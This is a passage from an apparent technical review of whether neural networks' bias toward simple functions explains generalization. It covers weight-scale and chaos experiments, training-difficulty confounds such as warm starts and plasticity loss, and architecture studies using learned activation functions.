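With cross-entropy, the loss used in the main experiments, Mingard and colleagues found only modest changes as σ increased. This is probably the most useful control in the study, because it shows that large weights alone are not enough to damage generalization. Enlarging the weights of a tanh network changes its prior and damages generalization, but doing the same to a ReLU network has little effect on either.

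With a squared-error loss, large initial weights made ReLU networks generalize badly too, even though the prior hadn't changed. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to scale, arguing that these networks start with very large outputs and end up with small margins, meaning that they only barely classify their training examples correctly. Squared error is very sensitive to the initial size of the outputs because it trains them toward exactly +1 or −1. Cross-entropy has no fixed target size and is much less sensitive.

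Large initial weights can also harm generalization in a way that the explanation based on the prior doesn't cover. This does little to weaken the main results, because they use cross-entropy loss. But a drop in accuracy after enlarging the initial weights does not necessarily come from a weaker simplicity bias, especially in experiments with a squared-error loss.

### Does the ranking ever reverse?

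In the main experiments, the gap between σ = 1 and σ = 8 shrinks on complex targets but does not reverse. A reversal would have been the strongest evidence for the mechanism claim.

The supplement contains two hints of a reversal. One is a PAC-Bayes bound, a theoretical guarantee that is tighter when a network's prior gives more probability to functions that fit the data. For the more complex targets, the error bound that Mingard and colleagues calculate is lower for σ = 8 than for σ = 1. Something like this has to happen, because the σ = 8 prior gives complex functions more probability. However, the bound only limits how large the error can be, and it relies on the extrapolated priors and on the assumption that all tables of the same complexity are equally likely.

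The other hint comes from the measured error on the parity function, which indicates whether the number of 1s among the inputs is even, so flipping any single input changes the answer. With five inputs and 16 training rows, the σ = 1 networks did worse on parity than random guessing. An unbiased learner therefore beats them on this target, but only by performing at chance, so this isn't a crossover either. With seven inputs and 100 training rows, however, networks generalized well on parity.

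Parity is also an awkward example of a complex function, because it can be defined in one sentence. So can another target in the supplement, which is 1 exactly when two particular inputs agree. Its table of 32 outputs is the pattern 1001 repeated eight times, which is simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure. Yet none of 100 million random networks at σ = 1 produced this table, and trained networks didn't generalize very well on it. A network's prior evidently depends on properties that a compression measure misses, and in this case at least, the prior predicted generalization better.

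### Digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues repeated the weight-scale experiment on images. They trained tanh networks of three depths, with layers 200 units wide, on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until the networks first classified every training image correctly. Larger initial weights and more layers each led to higher test error, as they had on the Boolean tables.

They couldn't list all the functions on images, so they measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, roughly the share of images with a differently labelled input nearby. By this measure, random networks were much more likely to compute complex functions at σ = 2 than at σ = 1. They also couldn't calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the data, so the image experiments have no equivalent of the successful prediction on Boolean tables. They describe the image results as consistent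 with a weaker simplicity bias, which is about as much as the data support.

Mingard and colleagues trained all these networks with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001, whatever their initial weights. A rate that works well for small initial weights may work badly for large ones. They say the results held up when they varied the learning rate, batch size and layer width. They don't report how many steps training took at each weight scale, or whether any runs failed to reach perfect training accuracy. The networks are therefore matched on training error but may have trained for different numbers of steps. The supplement also describes the MNIST data inconsistently. One passage describes all ten digit classes, while another describes a two-class version with 10,000 training images and 100 test images, which doesn't match the numbers in the paper.

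To vary the complexity of the target, Mingard and colleagues randomized from 5% to 80% of the MNIST training labels and trained 1,000 networks at each level. The more simplicity-biased networks did much better when the labels were clean, but their advantage shrank as more labels were randomized. This looks like the Boolean result, but it may not be the same effect. If the test labels stayed correct, the rule that the networks had to predict was as simple as before, and only the evidence for it got worse. The shrinking gap would then show that noise removes the advantage of a simplicity bias, but it would be weak evidence about targets that are themselves complex.

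### Is the system too small?

One referee, who never accepted the paper, called a ten-layer network with 40 units per layer and seven binary inputs "extremely unrealistic" and thought the title should refer only to that system. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from the Ising model, which leaves out most of what is in a real magnet. They argued that the puzzle of why networks don't overfit is fully present in their system, since the network can compute all 2^64 tables that fit the training data.

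This is a good answer to the complaint about size, because a small system is enough to show that a mechanism can operate, and in this one researchers can measure the prior instead of guessing it. But the system is also unusual because its training set contains half of all possible input combinations. Each test row has seven neighbours that differ from it in a single input, and on average three or four of them are in the training set. Generalizing here means filling in gaps between known rows, while an image classifier is trained on a tiny fraction of all possible images.

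An experiment added in response to this referee helps with that problem. It has 128 binary inputs, so even the largest training set, with 16,384 examples, covers almost none of the 2^128 possible inputs. Networks at σ = 1 and σ = 2 learned a target that copies the first input, and with enough data, networks with larger initial weights began to learn it too. None of the networks could learn a random target or the parity of all 128 inputs. The pattern holds when training examples are sparse, at least for a very easy target.

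Another referee had mixed feelings about the paper because they thought kernel theory might already explain why very wide networks generalize. Mingard and colleagues answered that researchers can use this theory to calculate the error from how well the kernel matches the target, but that it doesn't explain why the two should match. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how networks come to fit their data, credits Mingard and colleagues with demonstrating that a move towards chaotic behaviour weakens the bias and harms generalization. That is accurate, but it leaves open whether the weaker bias causes the harm. Apart from the cap on complexity, the experiments raise complexity in only one way, by pushing a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Depth and weight scale are separate settings, but both work this way,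 so they share side effects, including a change in how error signals travel back through the layers during training. ReLU networks don't become chaotic in the same way, so they can show that large weights are harmless without chaos, but they can't show whether chaos would still do harm if the prior stayed the same.

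## Whether harder training explains the accuracy losses

Larger initial weights may simply make gradient descent worse at finding good solutions, and matching networks on training accuracy doesn't rule this out. Two networks could both score 100% on the training images even if one stopped at the first solution near its starting weights and the other reached a much better one farther away.

Gradient descent may have difficulty reducing the training error at all, which researchers can study mathematically in very wide networks. It may also reduce the error easily but reach weights that generalize poorly. Researchers can study this second problem by deliberately giving networks bad starting weights.

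### Signals in a deep random network

Suppose two nearly identical inputs enter a deep tanh network with random weights. If the layers are very wide, each one multiplies the squared difference between the two signals by roughly

χ = σ² × average of (slope of tanh)²,

where σ is the weight scale and the average runs over the sums that the units receive. The slope is 1 at zero and close to 0 on the flat parts of the curve. When χ is below 1, differences fade, and after enough layers all inputs produce nearly the same output. This is the ordered regime. When χ is above 1, differences grow, and the network is in the chaotic regime. Ten layers with χ = 0.8 shrink a small squared difference to about a tenth of its size, while ten layers with χ = 1.5 enlarge it about 58 times. The error signals that travel back through the network during training fade or grow in much the same way.

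Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, conclude that networks started in either regime are difficult or impossible to train unless they are shallow enough for some information about the input to pass through. To predict the limiting depth, they train small auxiliary networks to reconstruct the input from each layer, and look for the layer after which the quality of the reconstruction stops changing. They consider deeper networks untrainable at any learning rate or batch size. If that were true of every chaotic network, the objection would be very strong.

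### Perfect training without generalization

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the chaotic regime. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. This kernel stays constant during training in an infinitely wide network, so they can calculate the whole course of training exactly.

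With a squared-error loss, the initial error on the training examples splits into separate components, one for each eigenvalue λ of the kernel. After training for a time t at learning rate η, the share of a component that remains is

e^(−ηλt).

The learning rate can't go much above 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, or the fastest component overshoots. The time needed to learn the slowest component is then proportional to the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If κ is a million, the network learns some parts of the labels about a million times more slowly than others.

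In the ordered regime, κ grows exponentially with depth. Training inputs become nearly indistinguishable to the network, so very deep ordered networks don't train, although ordered networks that do train should still generalize. On the boundary between the regimes, κ approaches (m + 2)/2 for m training examples, and predictions on new inputs shrink slowly toward zero, in proportion to 1/depth.

In the chaotic regime, each input's similarity to itself grows exponentially with depth, while its similarity to every other input stays finite. The rescaled kernel therefore approaches the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal. The kernel's condition number κ approaches 1, so training becomes as well conditioned as it can be. But the trained network's average prediction on new inputs shrinks exponentially towards zero with depth.

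A kernel with two training points shows why these go together. Suppose one training image has the label +1 and another has the label −1. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself and k to the other. The eigenvalues are 1 + k and 1 − k, so

κ = (1 + k)/(1 − k).

The prediction for a new image is (s − t)/(1 − k), where s is its similarity to the positive example and t is its similarity to the negative one. Xiao and colleagues use a toy model in which similarity is exp(−d²/h), where d is the distance between two inputs and h sets how slowly similarity falls with distance. Suppose the squared distance is 4 between the two training images, 1 between the new image and the positive example, and 3 between the new image and the negative one.

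| Reach h | Similarity k of the training images | Condition number κ | Prediction for the new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | about 4 × 10^(−18) | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

At h = 100 the training images look almost the same, so the network takes a long time to learn to label them differently, but it gives a sensible answer for the new image. At h = 0.1 each example is a separate problem, which makes training easy but prevents anything learned from one example from carrying over to other inputs. The network has only memorized its training data. Xiao and colleagues compare deep chaotic networks to hash functions, which assign unrelated codes to even very similar inputs.

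The last prediction in the table has the right sign, but it is too small to determine a real network's classification, because training starts from a random function rather than from zero. If the untrained network's output on the new image was −0.3, adding 0.00005 leaves it negative. On new inputs, a deep chaotic network still computes roughly the function it had before training.

Xiao and colleagues checked this on convolutional networks of ordinary width, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 400 combinations of weight scale and depth. Deep in the chaotic regime, every network reached perfect training accuracy, so difficulty reducing the training error can't explain why test accuracy was only around 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

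The result depends on the learning rate. In the chaotic regime, the largest eigenvalue grows exponentially with depth, so the highest usable learning rate shrinks exponentially. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, with χ = 1.5, the highest usable rate for ten layers is less than a hundredth of that for one. They set each network's rate to a tenth of its theoretical maximum. This choice probably accounts for much of their disagreement with Thurn and colleagues. Growing error signals make training fail at an ordinary learning rate, but a chaotic network still keeps its inputs apart, so it can memorize them if the steps are small enough.

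Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't directly apply if the network is too narrow or the learning rate is large. The Boolean networks of Mingard and colleagues were narrow and kept a strong simplicity bias even at σ = 8, so they were far from the limit in which the kernel becomes the identity. Still, the analysis establishes that chaos can destroy generalization while making training easier, at least in the sense of conditioning.

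### Is this complexity?

The mechanism claim fits the chaotic limit quite well. A network that generalizes no better than its random starting function, and differs from it only at the training points, will usually compute a very complex function by any compression measure. Such a network is also essentially the unbiased learner from the theory section.

However, one can explain the same failure by saying that the network doesn't share information between examples, without mentioning complexity. The two explanations make different predictions when a kernel suits a complex target. For example, a kernel that treats two binary inputs as similar when both have an even number of 1s or both have an odd number would generalize perfectly on the parity function from a few examples. Generalization therefore seems to depend on sharing information between inputs that have the same label, and simple functions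 do well when similar inputs tend to have the same label.

This also suggests why pushing a network into chaos doesn't produce a crossover. Extreme chaos removes the network's bias instead of shifting it toward some set of complex functions, so the network performs at chance on every target. An intervention that favoured particular complex functions would test the mechanism claim better.

### Large weights and lazy training

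Large initial weights could also lower accuracy by suppressing feature learning. If training moves a weight by 0.1, the weight changes by 20% if it started at 0.5 but only 2% if it started at 5. Researchers call training with such small relative changes lazy training.

There are two reasons to doubt that lazy training explains the main results. In the analysis by Xiao and colleagues, ordered and chaotic networks are equally lazy because both are infinitely wide, yet only the chaotic ones lose the ability to generalize as they get deeper. On the Boolean tables, very wide networks without feature learning gave much the same results as ordinary ones.

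The Boolean result doesn't carry over to photographs, where useful features are less obvious from the raw input. Lazy training may therefore explain some of the accuracy that Mingard and colleagues' image networks lost at large weight scales.

Real networks can also cross from one regime to the other as they train. In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a tanh network with one hidden layer to classify pictures of clothing. The network started in the ordered regime, and the variance of its weights grew steadily until it crossed into the chaotic regime. The test loss was lowest near the crossing. Weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights, could hold the network at the boundary, where its test accuracy was highest.

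Test loss often falls and then rises during training, and the weights were growing throughout, so this is not clear evidence that chaos harms generalization. The definition of chaos here also involves applying the hidden layer to its own output repeatedly, but the network applies it only once. A safer conclusion is that the weight scale may differ between the start and end of training, so a study should report both.

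### Bad starting points

The most dramatic examples of easy training with bad results come from Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of pixels in each copy, and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels as closely as its architecture allowed, then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels. They did this with four architectures on four image datasets.

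With plain gradient descent, the networks nearly always went on to fit the correct labels perfectly, about as quickly as networks with fresh random weights. But their test accuracy was up to 40% lower on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques: data augmentation, which here means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images; weight decay; and momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. The test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, were as follows.

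| Techniques added to plain gradient descent | Fresh random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Any one technique recovered most of the lost accuracy, and all three together recovered all of it. Liu and colleagues think this is because regularization makes complicated functions look worse throughout training, so gradient descent moves away from them. That may be right for augmentation and weight decay, but it explains the momentum result less naturally, because momentum doesn't penalize anything and yet recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by itself.

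A simpler explanation is that momentum makes the weights move further. Liu and colleagues used momentum of 0.9, which has roughly the effect of a learning rate ten times larger if successive steps point in similar directions. They used only standard learning-rate schedules, and they warn that an unusually large rate might let plain gradient descent recover from its bad start too. The 29-point loss in the first row may therefore depend heavily on the step size.

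A network can also escape a bad solution if its weights keep moving after it has fitted its data. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) started ResNet-18 from weights that gave perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 48% test accuracy. They produced these weights by the same method of training on random labels first. Ordinary gradient descent would stay there because it has no remaining error to correct. They instead flipped each training label at random with a probability of 20% whenever the network used it. The wrong labels kept changing the weights, and test accuracy rose to within 1% of a normally trained network's. From a second bad solution with 76% test accuracy, the network recovered completely.

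Damian and colleagues also have a mathematical explanation. If small movements of the weights raise the loss steeply, random knocks are costly, and their average effect is to push the network toward flatter regions, where such movements matter less. They prove that training with label noise behaves like minimizing

training loss + (ηv/B) × R,

where η is the learning rate, v is the variance of the noise, B is the number of examples per step, and R is a penalty that grows with the steepness of the surroundings. In the experiments, test accuracy rose as this steepness fell, and the effect was stronger at higher learning rates.

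These recoveries show that the same architecture could still reach good solutions on the same data. A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly and lose much of its test accuracy because of a fault that a different training procedure can repair. Studies that raise complexity can't rule out such a fault by matching training accuracy alone.

But these results don't prove that complexity was harmless. Training on random labels first raises complexity, and plain gradient descent then seems to have changed the resulting complex function only enough to fit the correct labels. By several measures, the final functions in Liu and colleagues' experiments were more complex. The networks had larger weight norms, and tiny changes to an image were more likely to flip its predicted label. The remedies might have worked by making the function simpler or by letting the weights move away from the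 bad start, and in these experiments the two happened together.

### Warm starts

Accuracy can also fall without training on wrong labels. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a dataset and then continued on all of it. These warm-started networks were less accurate on new images than networks trained on all the data from fresh random weights. With Adam, warm-starting lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.4% to 35.0% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the warm-started and fresh networks both fitted all their training data.

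Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, lost very little accuracy. Its loss surface has a single valley, so the starting point has almost no influence on where training ends. Training a deep network can end in many places, and a few passes through half of the data were enough to make Ash and Adams' network end in one of the worse ones.

Ash and Adams then tried all combinations of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both stages of training. Some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first stage, so training had closed the gap by largely erasing the old weights. Weight penalties and two other kinds of regularization improved accuracy without closing the gap. The learning rate may explain why weight decay succeeded after training on random labels but not here.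 Liu and colleagues started at 0.1, while Ash and Adams used 0.001 in these tests. The shrinkage per step is proportional to the learning rate, so weight decay of the same strength would erase the old weights a hundred times more slowly at 0.001 than at 0.1.

The most informative result comes from shrink and perturb, a remedy in which Ash and Adams multiply every weight by a constant between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise before the second stage. In a ReLU network without additive constants or normalization, this rescaling leaves the decision boundary unchanged. In a ResNet, which has normalization, only extreme shrinking damages the classifier. Yet accuracy after further training generally improved as they shrank the weights more, even though the network's function was still nearly as complex when that training began.

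Shrinking does change how the network responds to new data. A warm-started network is already confident about the examples it was trained on, so almost all of the error signal comes from the new ones. Shrinking reduces that confidence, so the old and new examples then affect the weights about equally. This suggests that at least part of the accuracy loss from warm-starting comes from how training proceeds, separately from the complexity of the starting function. The test is not perfectly clean, because the best results usually involved some added noise, which can change the function slightly.

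In some setups, the cause may simply be a learning rate that has fallen too low. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then for 160 passes on the full dataset. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% with every pass, so after 100 passes on the small dataset, training on the full dataset began at about 0.005. Warm-started networks did worse, and the gap grew with the length of the first stage. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the start of the second stage, the gap disappeared.

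Pawlak ran similar tests in which the first stage of training used all the images in a degraded form. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a first stage lowers final accuracy because it is complex. In the most severe versions, heavy blurring or pixelation reduced final accuracy more than Gaussian noise did, even though blurring leaves only broad, slowly varying patterns, which are simple by most measures. At moderate severity, Gaussian noise did more harm than blurring, so simple starts are not always worse. But a network can evidently get stuck after learning features that are too simple, as well as after memorizing noise.

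### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now usually treat warm starts as one instance of a wider problem, loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity when further training can't improve its performance as effectively as it can improve a freshly initialized network's. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) lists reports of the problem in every major type of network, including the transformers behind language models. *FIRE* (2026) emphasizes that it harms generalization as well as the ability to fit new data, so a network can have the problem and still reach zero training error.

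The warning signs of lost plasticity listed in *FIRE* include units that have stopped responding, shifts in the sums that units receive, and growing weights. A tanh network with large initial weights also has extreme sums before training begins. A critic could therefore argue that such a network has symptoms of lost plasticity from the start, and that its poor test accuracy is another case of the same condition.

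This is a reasonable suspicion but not yet an explanation, since *AltNet* describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown. The networks in the weight-scale experiments also start fresh, with no earlier task to unlearn. For networks that do have an earlier task, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is less of a problem when the task changes gradually.

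Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) offer a different theoretical account in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They describe loss of plasticity as a trap, a region of weights that gradient descent can't leave once it enters. For instance, two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights always receive identical updates, so they remain copies of each other and the network is effectively smaller. Joudaki and colleagues argue that processes that help generalization on a fixed task, such as compressing the network's representations into fewer dimensions, also steer the network toward these traps.

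If they are right, a preference for simple functions can itself make a network harder to train later. Similarly, in the conditioning results for very deep networks, ordered networks are hard to train and chaotic ones are easy. In both cases, raising complexity seems more likely to make training easier than harder, contrary to the objection's premise.

### Which losses come from training

Training difficulty is the obvious explanation when a network doesn't fit its training data, or when most runs fail and the researchers analyse only the runs that succeed. It also explains much of the accuracy loss after warm starts and after training on random labels, since changing the learning rate or momentum can remove most or all of that loss without changing the architecture or the training data.

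Harder training does not explain the collapse in accuracy deep in the chaotic regime, where training is well conditioned and every network fits its data. It also does not explain most of the result on Boolean tables, because Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions fairly well from random networks and the data, without gradient descent. A more direct test of the same point is to sample random networks until some fit the data, with no training.

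The objection applies more strongly to the image experiments of Mingard and colleagues. These experiments used early stopping and small steps, which both keep a network near its starting weights, where a bad start does the most damage. The pattern reportedly held at other learning rates, but better training might still recover some of the accuracy lost on images.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a training problem. Suppose a network starts with large weights, computes a complex function, and ends training at a nearby function that fits the data but is still complex. We could correctly say either that gradient descent got stuck or that a weaker simplicity bias led to a worse solution. It is more useful to test whether the accuracy loss persists when gradient descent can realistically reach functions further from where it started.

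### Controls for training difficulty

A fair comparison needs a separately tuned learning rate for each setting, since a single rate for all weight scales may be close to the highest workable rate for one network and far below it for another. It isn't obvious which networks a shared rate would favour. Researchers should choose each rate by the network's accuracy on held-out examples separate from the final test set, because the rate that fits the training data fastest may not produce the network that generalizes best.

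Networks should also train for an equal number of steps, which stopping at the first perfect fit doesn't ensure. Researchers could, with little extra effort, test every network twice, once at its first perfect fit and again after a large, fixed number of steps. If the accuracy gap closes between the two tests, the complex solution was temporary, and further training replaced it with a better one.

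Comparing optimizers helps test this explanation because accuracy losses due to training tend to depend on the optimizer. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Ash and Adams found a warm-start gap of 1.9 points with plain gradient descent and 0.1 with Adam. For a three-layer tanh network on the same images, the order reversed, with gaps of 1.1 points for gradient descent and 7.3 for Adam. A loss caused by the complexity of the functions that an architecture favours should vary less between optimizers.

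Momentum is a better control than weight decay, although both helped after training on random labels. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so in a tanh network it gradually reverses the intervention and can move the network out of the chaotic regime. If adding weight decay removes the accuracy loss, we can't tell whether it did so by improving training or by reversing the intervention.

Finally, a study should report how far each network moves from its initial weights, because a network that barely moved may have trained lazily or got stuck. Liu and colleagues divide this distance by the size of the final weights, so shrinking the weights can raise the score. After the bad start, ResNet-18 scored 0.2 with plain gradient descent and 12.4 with all three techniques. But a network that only divided all its weights by 13 would score 12, possibly without changing a single classification. Ash and Adams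 use the correlation between initial and final weights, which uniform shrinking doesn't affect. Measuring how much the inner layers' responses changed would be better still, because it would also show whether the network had learned any features.

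## Experiments that change the architecture, and the role of effective capacity

Pushing a network into chaos mostly removes its bias toward particular functions. Researchers can instead bias it toward particular complex functions by changing its architecture, for example by replacing its activation function. But this can change both the functions the network tends to learn and its effective capacity, which is the set of functions that training can reach.

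Suppose a network has one input and one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. Each unit adds one kink to the output, so the output can have at most 32 kinks. Replacing ReLU with a jagged activation function that has 50 kinks raises this limit to 1,600 without changing the number of weights. If the new network does better on a complicated target, it may be biased toward functions more like the target, or the ReLU network may have been unable to represent the target at all.

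### Separating preference from capacity

One way to measure capacity is to train on random labels, which have no pattern to learn. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes a standard measure of this kind, Rademacher complexity, as the average capacity of a class of models to classify randomly assigned labels. Large networks can fit any labels on a small dataset, so it is more useful to compare how many random labels each network can fit in a fixed number of training steps. If two networks fit equally many random labels but only one generalizes when trained on real labels, capacity in this sense doesn't explain the difference.

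Comparing networks with equal training error is a weaker check, because it shows that both could fit the examples but not that both could learn the target function. If the target has a known rule and few possible inputs, researchers can also train each network on every input. A network that fits them all can evidently learn the target, so if it generalizes badly when trained on only half of them, the likely cause is a bias toward some other function.

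### The preferred complexity of untrained networks

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied architectures without training them. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs and one output, and computed the output at every point of a 64 × 64 grid. The resulting greyscale image looks smooth if the network's function is simple and speckled if it is complex.

Their main complexity measure treats this image as a sum of waves. If a_k is the strength of the waves with frequency k, the complexity is the average frequency weighted by strength:

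Σ |a_k| k / Σ |a_k|

For example, a function with 90% of its strength at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 20 scores 2.9. Teney and colleagues also used a version with polynomials instead of waves, and a Lempel-Ziv measure of how well the grid compresses. The measures were closely correlated.

Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units computed much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity very low for every activation function. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of transformers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues conclude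 that neural networks are biased toward a level of complexity that depends on the architecture, and have no inherent bias toward simplicity.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), which applies networks to functions from physics, ranks activation functions differently. It states that the kinks in ReLU weaken the bias toward low frequencies, and that tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave smoother predictions than ReLU. Both rankings could be right, because tanh networks are simple when their weights are small.

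Width changes a network's capacity but had no effect on preferred complexity in the 2024 study, which makes it a useful control. If a ReLU network does badly only because it lacks capacity, widening it should help.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. The network adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and training adjusts their strengths and positions. When trained on 40% of the pixels of a photograph, it fitted those perfectly but filled in the rest essentially at random, while ordinary networks trained on the same pixels produced a recognizable picture. The network had enough capacity and trained without trouble, so its failure is good evidence that a network needs some preference to generalize. It doesn't show that the preference has to be for simple functions.

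### Training on targets of known complexity

Teney and colleagues used a task in which each input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and the label depends on the remainder when the list's sum is divided by M. Inputs with a remainder of at most M/2 get one label, and the rest get the other. The experiments used M = 10, 7 and 4. With a smaller M, the label switches more often as the sum grows, so the target function has a higher frequency.

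ReLU networks solved only the version with M = 10. On the other two, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on the test data. Teney and colleagues then trained networks with other activation functions, multiplying every sum by a constant α before applying the activation function. A larger α raises the preferred complexity of these networks. With a well-chosen α, some of them learned all three versions. For Gaussian units, the best α was larger for the harder targets.

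This is the crossover that the weight-scale experiments didn't find. Raising α helps on a complex target and hurts on a simple one. Capacity in the sense of what the network can represent doesn't explain it, because

α(Wx + b) = (αW)x + (αb).

A network can represent the same functions with different values of α by rescaling its weights, but the functions that training can reach in a limited time may still depend on α.

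α mimics larger weights but avoids only some of their side effects on optimization, although Teney and colleagues say it avoids them all. They trained with Adam, whose steps don't depend much on the size of the error signal, so the weights can change by about the same percentage per step for any α. This avoids the lazy training that large initial weights can cause. But α still multiplies the error signal at every layer during backpropagation, just as larger weights would. If anything, this should make training harder at large α, where the networks did best on the hardest target.

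The result has some limits. Teney and colleagues located the best α by fitting a quadratic curve to scattered accuracies. They trained for 3,000 steps, which may be too few, because ReLU networks sometimes start to generalize on remainder problems long after fitting the training data. Some activation functions also failed at every α. This is hard to reconcile with the formal version of their hypothesis, in which the architecture whose learned functions are closer in complexity to the target always generalizes better. In their discussion, they claim only that matching the complexity is beneficial but not sufficient.

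Teney and colleagues also separated the effect of the architecture from that of the starting function. Ramasinghe and colleagues had concluded that starting with a complex function causes a network to end training with one. Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on high-frequency waves, then on lower-frequency ones. The high frequencies remained for a while but disappeared with enough training. They call these results preliminary. If the results hold up, the architecture's bias outlasts the temporary effect of a complex starting function.

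### Learning an activation function for each dataset

Remainder problems are artificial, so a crossover on them could have little practical importance. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks people care about on which ReLU is a poor choice, by fitting a new activation function to each dataset.

The activation function is a curve defined by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points, usually between −5 and 5, with straight lines in between. It can therefore be smooth, jagged or periodic. Teney and colleagues learn it with two nested loops:

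1. The inner loop gives a network fresh random weights and trains it on part of the training data, with the curve held fixed.
2. The outer loop measures the network's error on held-out examples and adjusts the heights of the curve to reduce that error.

Each round uses new weights and a new split of the data, so that the curve doesn't suit only one network. At the end, they freeze the curve and train a new network with it in the ordinary way.

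They measure complexity by total variation. They draw a straight path between two training examples with different labels and add up how much the network's output fluctuates along it, ignoring any steady rise or fall from one end to the other. They average the total over 200 paths.

#### Images

On four standard image datasets, learned activation functions brought little benefit, with slight gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Those initialized as ReLU became very similar to GELU, which was already popular. Teney and colleagues conclude that ReLU is close to optimal for image classification, probably because researchers chose it by trial and error on tasks like these.

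This supports simplicity less than it might seem to. Curves that started out flat turned into small wavelets, which look nothing like ReLU, and they worked equally well. Among the image classifiers, accuracy also did not clearly correlate with complexity. ReLU may work well on images for reasons that total variation doesn't capture.

The results changed when the networks had to output the class number as a single value. The images are the same, but the target is more awkward. A CIFAR-10 network, for instance, has to give ships a value between those for horses and trucks. Teney and colleagues rounded each output to the nearest class number and counted how many were right. With four hidden layers, the accuracies were as follows.

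| Dataset | ReLU | Curve learned on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

On this task, more complex networks were more accurate, and networks with learned curves were more complex than ReLU networks. Learned curves did improve accuracy, but random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so neither CIFAR-10 network learned very much. On SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned curves had different accuracies even at the same complexity, so complexity measured by total variation can't explain the whole gain.

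#### Tables

Neural networks often do worse on tabular data than boosted decision trees, which combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules. In a table, a small change to one entry, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, whereas similar images usually have the same label.

On 16 real datasets of this kind, ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, and replacing the ReLU with a learned curve closed the gap. Networks that also applied a separate learned curve to each column did best, and sometimes beat the trees. These networks learned sharp boundaries at particular values of individual columns, as trees do.

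Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some datasets, where ReLU did quite well, and at higher complexity on others, where the learned curves helped more. This is probably the most important result in the study, because nobody designed these targets to be complex. But the networks may have benefited from sharp boundaries in the right places, and their higher complexity may have been just a consequence of those boundaries.

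#### Remainder problems and shortcuts

Teney and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned curve reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner than ReLU networks. A single curve learned on 22 such tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

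The curves learned for these additions look like sine waves, which repeat, as remainders do when the sum grows. The networks may therefore have benefited more from the right kind of pattern than from complexity in general. But ReLU networks that had learned to generalize stayed accurate when training continued, while some networks with learned curves became less accurate.

To study shortcuts, Teney and colleagues joined an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image, in which either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and performed at chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph, and each steered training toward the intended feature. Both functions came from the same family, so extra flexibility can't easily explain why they had opposite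 effects. But after enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature.

### Does a learned curve add capacity or tuning?

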